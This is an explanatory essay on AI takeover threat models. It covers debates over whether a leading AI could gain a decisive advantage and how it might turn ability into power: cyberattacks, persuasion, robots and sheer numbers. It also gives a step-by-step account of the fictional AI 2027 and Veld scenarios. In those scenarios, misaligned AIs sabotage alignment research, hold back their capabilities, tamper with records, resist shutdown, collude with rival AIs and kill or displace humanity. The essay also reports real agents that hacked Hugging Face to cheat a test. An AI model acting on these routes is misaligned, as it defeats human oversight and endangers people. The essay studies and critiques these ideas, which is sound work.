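Published research matters too, and it created a problem for an influential version of this argument. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought that a lead could be decisive even if AI took years to rise. He judged that a 30-year lead in technology was enough for conquest in the industrial era. He reasoned that if AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and that leads of that length are fairly common.

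He found the mistake a few months later and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field discovers ten ideas a month and the leader has 30 that nobody else knows, so its rivals are three months behind. If the whole field speeds up to 100 ideas a month and publishes most of them, those 30 secrets give the leader a lead of only nine days. It would need 300 secrets to stay three months ahead.

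If every company keeps its discoveries to itself, the leader's head start doesn't shrink. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In this comparison, published ideas are a strong wind pushing both cars. He guessed that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a rise lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

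AI companies now have strong reasons for secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing in 2008 about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the best ones secret until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive than everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of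 small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He also listed conditions that stop a winner from pulling far ahead. Leaks help rivals copy the winner's ideas, and shared standards make those ideas easier to use. When firms buy from one another, the winner's success also enriches its suppliers. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but gained little advantage over the rest of Western Europe.

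Yudkowsky thought that an AI rewriting itself would be different, because each improvement would go directly into the system making the improvements. Changing its own code would also be easier than adapting the change for a rival with a different design, so most improvements would stay with the AI that made them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how capable an AI would have to be to take over the world. Hanson reckoned it would have to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person, ten billion being the world's population to the nearest power of ten. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled its ability would make it only about a million times as capable as before. Yudkowsky replied that the abilities of separate minds don't add up in this way. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do what a person can.

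Yudkowsky said his argument would still work if the AI's rise took two years. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, judged that Hanson's predictions had done somewhat better than Yudkowsky's because developers had settled on similar designs, improvements spread easily between projects, and progress depended on huge amounts of compute. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer might run a mind as capable as a person's. He was right, however, to expect AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains, and to dismiss Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson considered promising.

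Brain copies were central to Hanson's picture of the future. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, this is one reason Paul Christiano became the main defender of gradual progress. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would be equivalent to $10 trillion a year, still a modest share of world output.

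Anthropic now spends on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and a 250-fold rise from $40 billion would reach the same $10 trillion. So Christiano's calculation is much less reassuring than it was in 2014, although a company of that size is much harder for governments to overlook.

### How closely the leaders follow each other

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines scores on many tasks into an index. These are the best scores for three developers, taken from Artificial Analysis (2026), its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and its *Claude Fable 5.2 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

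| Developer | 27 October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 57 | 62 |
| Google | 50 | 60 |

Google narrowed its gap with the leader from eight points to five in three weeks, and its new model scored higher than October's leader. The ranking also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark that covers chip design, cybersecurity, finance and other valuable work.

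This looks closer to what Hanson expected than to what Yudkowsky did. But the scores cover only released models, and a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself might not release the best version. The feedback loop that METR studied at Anthropic is also partly local, as Yudkowsky expected, since each model helps that company's own researchers first. Nobody outside the companies can tell how large the hidden gaps are.

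### Turning ability into power

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) defines the "dominance doctrine" as the view that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds a version of it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. The doctrine is about people who keep control of their AI, but a misaligned system could seek power by the same routes.

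Cyberattacks need the least physical industry. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took over some of its servers within days. An attacker with a large lead might break into far more important systems, and three months' lead could be enough. Keeping control of them is harder, because people can disconnect machines, restore backups and switch to offline equipment.

Influencing decision-makers also takes few machines. Kokotajlo imagines an AI company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some skulduggery rather than by fighting a war, probably after its own AI systems have taken over the company. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards, but both had many local allies, and disease killed huge numbers of their opponents. An AI could likewise find human factions willing to help it. It might persuade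 one official in an afternoon, but winning an election or replacing a country's generals could take years.

An AI could earn money quickly by trading or selling software. It could then buy chips and pay for help, but only while banks, courts and suppliers cooperate. Christiano thinks a dominant company is more likely to lose its assets to government confiscation than to steal the world's resources without serious consequences.

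Robots and new weapons need factories, materials and testing. Suppose an AI controls 10,000 robots that can build more robots. Reaching ten million takes ten doublings, or five years if the number doubles every six months and ten months if it doubles every month. Even at the faster rate, the number of robots would grow only eightfold during a three-month lead.

Hanson made a similar point about manufacturing. Most production depends on a worldwide network of suppliers, so an AI would struggle to build an army unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that a very intelligent system might start from biology, since living cells already contain tiny factories that can copy themselves. Hanson thought this only showed how extreme an intelligence Yudkowsky was assuming. If Yudkowsky is right, the need for physical industry may not give people much extra time, but his reply relies on an ability that no AI has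 shown.

Wu points out that rivals don't have to match the leader, because stopping someone from taking control usually takes less time than taking it. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States didn't have an atomic bomb until 1945, and the bomb didn't give it control of the world. The argument is good where defence is easier than attack, but weaker for cyberattacks, where the attacker needs only one flaw and the defender has to protect everything.

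An AI could cause a catastrophe long before it could govern. To stay in control, it would need someone or something to run the power stations, replace broken chips and make new ones, and for now people do nearly all of that work. A system that wanted lasting control would therefore have a reason to wait until robots could do it, but a reckless system might not wait.

### Could ordinary AI systems win by numbers?

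Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, that AI wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity. He supposes that AI systems have human-like skills and coordinate against people, and then works out what they could do.

Training an AI takes far more compute than running one copy. Karnofsky estimates that the chips used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, buy more chips and find ways to run more copies on each one.

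Today's numbers are smaller. All the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have run about 240 million digital workers, at Epoch AI's rough figure of 15 per H100-equivalent. No single developer had more than about a tenth of those chips. The workers also aren't fully human-level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

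Karnofsky argues that AI systems could recruit people, operate machines remotely and pay for what they needed, even without bodies. He acknowledges that people could make things harder for the systems by switching off their servers. But he thinks a large population of AI systems would still find a safe base, perhaps on property rented by human allies, or on a company's own servers while appearing to do the company's work.

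Karnofsky also doubts that warning signs would save us. People in a revolution often avoid hopeless attacks and then rise up together when they see a chance, and AI systems might do the same. The incidents of 2026 only partly fit his view. As he expected, companies kept using AI despite scattered misbehaviour. But the agents attacked when it seemed useful for a test rather than waiting for a good moment, which gave people a chance to study them and strengthen their defences.

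His argument is convincing about what a huge, united population of capable AI systems could do. Most of the doubt is about why they would unite, a question he leaves for later essays. Agents from one company have worked together for days, but copies spread across many companies would have to stay hidden and loyal to one another for months or years.

### Would rival AI systems protect people?

If AI systems don't unite, they might keep one another in check. In a 2007 talk, Steve Omohundro suggested a society of people and many AI systems under a constitution that all of them had an interest in defending. He said people probably couldn't keep watch over such fast minds, "but AIs could monitor AIs".

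Wu argues that competition among AI systems would be safer for people than rule by one AI, even if none of the systems cared about people. If one AI tried to wipe people out, another might intervene because human extinction would benefit its rival more. This protection is weak because it lasts only while people are useful in the competition. In Wu's own worst case, AI systems enslave people at first and later let them die out.

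Systems that really served people would be better guards, provided they were close to the leader in ability. A guard 30 months of progress behind would be like GPT-4o trying to catch Claude Fable 5.2 in a lie. The guards would also need to run on their own chips and not share the same flaws, or whatever disabled one might disable them all.

Even then, one rival changing sides could decide the outcome. Suppose a misaligned leader has 40% of the world's AI capability and four rivals have 15% each, or 60% together. If the leader persuades one rival to join it, the two would have 55%. The leader could offer that rival a good share of what they win, as in the bargaining examples, and people would have little to offer it instead.

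Yudkowsky made a harsher version of this point to Hanson. Many AI systems might grow together without any of them dominating, and then find that they would all benefit from removing the slow, defenceless people who contributed nothing. Hanson replied, as in his comparison with a retiree abroad, that AI systems would protect the institutions they needed to cooperate with each other. Yudkowsky thought that human cooperation depends heavily on honour and shared morality, which AI systems might lack.

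Rival AI systems could also agree on rules that exclude people, so competition between them offers the most protection while people still own the chips and can choose which systems to support. Competition helps if people use that time to build reliable ways of correcting AI, but it may not help if the competitors spend the time racing one another.

### What would make control last

A lead lasts if the advantages it brings widen the gap faster than rivals can close it. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled two competing economies to find out when a temporary lead in AI becomes a lasting obstacle for the other side. A much simpler example than RAND's model shows why small differences in how quickly rivals catch up matter. If a leader's advantages widen the gap by 10% a month, the gap doubles in about 14 months when leaks and copying close 5% of it each month, but halves in about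 the same time when they close 15%.

A leader that gained control of the chip supply could change these numbers permanently. It wouldn't have to find and destroy every small AI in hiding, as long as none of them could get enough chips to become a threat.

Human empires have often broken up when a ruler died or the heirs fought. An AI could avoid death by copying itself, but conflict might remain, because copies with different experiences could come to want different things, and each new successor might have slightly different aims. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won with obedient AI might not stay stable internally either, since the same systems that defeated its enemies could help a small group seize the state.

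## Two written scenarios, step by step

Few people have tried to write the whole catastrophe as a story, with dates, companies and AI systems that make particular choices. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has produced two such stories. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *AI 2027*, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and threw away several drafts along the way. Steven Veld wrote the second, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, with the group's help in early 2026.

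Both scenarios are fiction. Their writers invented the companies and had to choose the AI systems' goals, which nobody knows how to predict.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, the leading American developer, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses each AI system to help build the next.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Pace of software progress, compared with people working alone |
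|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5× |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3× |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4× |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 25× |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50× |

In February, China steals Agent-2, which keeps DeepCent within a few months of the lead. In March, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed. Software progress becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still need chips and each extra programmer helps less than the last. It speeds up much more later, when AI also gets good at deciding which experiments to run.

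Agent-4 is misaligned. AI 2027 supposes that Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check it. Agent-4 therefore treats OpenBrain's written principles much as an ambitious chief executive treats regulations. It doesn't try to leave, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its successor.

OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious of Agent-4. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment research, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. A committee of company leaders and government officials discusses whether to stop using Agent-4. DeepCent is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

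Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to much of the American government, and December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control. In 2028 Agent-5 reaches an understanding with DeepCent's system, which is also misaligned but has somewhat different aims. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is arming, and both countries give AI special zones where it can build robots and factories with little regulation. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

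In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race. They replace both AI systems with Consensus-1, a successor that the two systems designed together. The governments believe it will serve both nations, but it inherits the aims of the systems that designed it. It waits until the robot economy can run without people, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

The two systems merge very late in this story, after people have already lost control, so the merger mainly removes the last rival that might have interfered. It happens in public, with both governments' approval.

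*AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another when researchers question them. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent system. This ending also includes a treaty AI, but this time the American system is aligned and only the Chinese one is not.

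### Three systems and a bargain

Veld keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but changes two main assumptions. In Veld's version, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent, and AI more persuasive.

Power becomes more concentrated in five steps:

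1. China steals Agent-4. The system expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets the theft succeed.
2. DeepCent tells its own system, Deep-1, to study the stolen copy. The two secretly join forces, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout the company. Veld compares this to a "corporate merger".
3. Elaris takes over NeuroMorph, whose shareholders receive 40% of the combined company.
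4. The American president uses emergency powers to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris.
5. The three leading AI systems design a joint successor, again called Consensus-1.

The arrangement between Agent-4 and Deep-1 is looser than the mergers Wei Dai had in mind. Each system keeps its own aims, and later they claim separate shares of the universe. They cooperate because neither can seize power alone.

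People do better here than in *AI 2027*, partly because an early accident gets Congress's attention. NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, and four patients die. When evidence against Agent-4 leaks, the government has Agent-4 and Elaris's system, Elara-3, investigate each other. Elara-3 is aligned and reaches the right conclusion, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and makes Elara-3 look suspicious too, so the experts can't be sure which to believe. The president orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway, but copies survive abroad, and more than a dozen governments begin using them because they fear American domination.

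By late November 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2, as DeepCent's improved system is now called, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. Elara-3 has more compute and will soon be far ahead of them. After failing to provoke a world war, they offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. Under the deal, Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government.

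Elara-3 tells the White House everything. The other two tell their governments only about the public part of the deal, an AI arms-control treaty. To enforce both parts, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and these chips must be new ones that can't run anything else. Making them takes most of a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of AI compute, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and hope that less than 5% is hidden somewhere. They then fit the large data centres with devices that let inspectors check that nobody is training AI there. After that, they restore the connections and gradually bring the data centres back online.

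The terms are surprisingly good for the weaker side. If Elara-3 has a 90% chance of winning, it should prefer a guaranteed quarter of the universe to fighting only if it values the whole universe at no more than about 1.11 times as much as a quarter (1 ÷ 0.9). That could be true. Most people wouldn't accept a 10% chance of losing everything for more galaxies, and even a victory would cost many lives. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have gained from any combined share above 10%, so Elara-3 might have kept far more than a quarter by negotiating harder.

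| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Competing-AIs scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Superhuman AI researcher in September 2027, superintelligence by December | Superhuman AI researcher in September 2027, then a near-total halt in early 2028 |
| Leading systems | Two, one American and one Chinese | Three by the end, from four leading companies at the start |
| Who merges with whom | The American and Chinese systems, through Consensus-1 | Agent-4 allies with Deep-1; American companies pool their compute; all three systems build Consensus-1 |
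| Where human control fails | The committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs its own successor | China takes Agent-4 before the shutdown order, and DeepCent's staff already leave most decisions to AI |
| Outcome for people | Almost everyone dies in 2030 | People survive but lose three quarters of the universe |

### What the authors doubt

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, commented on Veld's story. He found its rush of crises followed by a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the role-playing exercises his group runs. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out. He also admits a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 lets people shut it down.

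Veld thinks the treaty could plausibly have collapsed, and wrote the version where it holds partly because that was easier to work out. Veld also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. The two stories' agreement is weak evidence that rival AI systems would tend to end up with a joint successor, because Veld borrowed the idea from *AI 2027* and worked with its authors.

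In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained why *AI 2027* has only one leading American company. OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, and by the time the race had tightened, changing the story would have meant rewriting nearly all of it. Lifland now expects a close race, which could make companies more reckless. But the public would also see powerful models sooner, and rival systems could help watch for one that had escaped.

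Lifland is also less than 50% confident that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone. Keeping people alive would take very little of its resources, so even a slight concern for them might be enough for it to spare them. Many of the authors were close to 50% on this question when they wrote the story, so the deaths in 2030 are one of its less certain parts.

### Would these systems trust each other?

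Gatlen finds the deal between DeepCent's system and Agent-5 in *AI 2027* implausible, mostly because DeepCent's system couldn't check what Agent-5 was putting into the successor. In early 2028 DeepCent's system is only mildly superhuman, while Agent-5 is on its way to being far beyond any human genius. It's hard to see why Agent-5 would share anything, but a weaker system could still do serious damage, for example by getting its government to threaten the stronger one's data centres. Gatlen gives a 70% chance that DeepCent's system has enough influence to be worth a deal.

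Gatlen suggests a lottery instead. Suppose a fight would destroy both systems half the time, with Agent-5 winning 40% of the time and DeepCent's system 10%. If they agreed to delete one at random, with an 80% chance that Agent-5 survives and a 20% chance that DeepCent's system does, each would double its chance of survival. But no third party is strong enough to ensure that the loser is deleted.

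Veld's story handles inequality between the systems better than *AI 2027*, where the weaker system's bargaining power is much less clear. In Veld's story, Agent-4 is cleverer than Deep-1 but has lost its chips. Deep-1 has chips and needs Agent-4's ideas, and neither can easily get what it needs elsewhere. The American side has the most compute, but a war could hurt it badly.

Gatlen also doubts that Agent-4 would be so willing to build Agent-5. Agent-4 has about a month to make sure that a more powerful system will share its aims, which is the problem people have just failed to solve. Gatlen gives a 7% chance that it could do this well enough in that time, and a 21% chance that it would believe it had succeeded. If it didn't, it might quietly slow the work down, and Gatlen thinks a delay of three months or more would then be slightly more likely than not. Gatlen says these numbers are intuitions.

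*AI 2027* does allow for some of this. As Lifland told AXRP, Agent-4 holds back a little on capabilities to gain time for alignment. In the story, its 300,000 copies also work at 60 times human speed, which gives it 1.5 million years of researcher time in one month, far more than any human team has. Copying aims that already exist in one network may also be easier than instilling new ones. Gatlen's objection is therefore stronger against the one-month timetable than against the step itself. Even a cautious Agent-4 couldn't delay forever, because DeepCent's system is close behind.

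A reader commenting on Veld's story made a different complaint, arguing that four hospital deaths would be in the news for a day and then forgotten, and that the government would never respond as capably as it does in the story. Nobody died in the AI incidents of summer 2026, so they don't test this.

### What a story can and can't show

Writing a scenario out in full is a good way to find missing steps, because the writers have to decide why Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain, why the committee lets it carry on, and who makes the replacement chips. The team also tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't find one with believable politics. That result is useful, though it may partly reflect what these writers could imagine.

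A story can show that a set of steps fits together but not how likely they are, and a vivid story may make them feel more likely than it should. Lifland thinks the specific aims AI 2027 gives Agent-4 had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Each added detail makes the exact story less likely, but that doesn't mean the danger is small, because many other sets of details could end just as badly.

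Choosing the most likely event every time doesn't solve the problem. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who picks the most likely option each month will never include such an event, but over three years there is a 67% chance of at least one (1 − 0.97^36).

### How the predictions have fared

Because *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, people can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the things they could measure moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 held up well, including its prediction that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use.

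The table compares some predictions with what happened. The results for 2025 come from Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, and the later figures come from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best agents solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
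| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| One American company leads its rivals by three to nine months | In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 65, 62 and 60 on the same index |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 | About 10% of the compute sold since 2022 went to China |

The prediction about the length of task that AI can complete is harder to grade because the graph published with the story contained an error. Progress was 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but slightly ahead of the authors' model's actual prediction.

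An independent count had similar results. *AI 2027 Tracker: One Year of Predictions vs Reality*, from April 2026, rates 27 of the 53 predictions it lists as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, 13 were just beginning to show results, and nine couldn't yet be tested.

Some of the story's most important political events have not happened. In the story, China starts gathering its best researchers and much of its compute into one national project in mid-2026, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are still separate developers. The story's Agent-4 also misbehaves differently from real agents so far. It hides its aims and waits, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, in July 2026 did so to cheat on a test. The steps that matter most for the catastrophe, from the theft of Agent-2 to Consensus-1, were still in the future in December 2026.

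### The authors' changing timelines

The title has confused many people, because most of the authors never thought AI was more likely than not to reach this level by 2027. *Footnotes*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, gives the authors' median dates for artificial general intelligence as 2028 to 2035. The year 2027 was roughly the single most likely one. To see how the median and the most likely year can differ, suppose someone gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and 2029 a 10% chance, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Scott Alexander, another author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

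In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction of doom. Some of them had compared his old most likely year with a new median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians themselves, for AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
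|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

So there was a real delay of two to four years, but the forecasts then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) covers an earlier milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than he expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly closer again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

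The biggest change followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, to calculate that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. They estimate that this happened five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will be better off with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They make both forecasts on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, and they call for a pause.

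Being five months ahead is compatible with the earlier grade of 65–75%, because the grade averaged many measures across the industry in 2025, while the five-month figure is an estimate of one measure at one company in autumn 2026. That figure is also uncertain because it depends on METR's estimate. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic's speedup would be only 1.3-fold, and if AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.24-fold. *AI 2027* has software progress running 50% faster in early 2026, which makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast if software accounts for half of it. In that case, the world in late 2026 would be more than six months behind the story.
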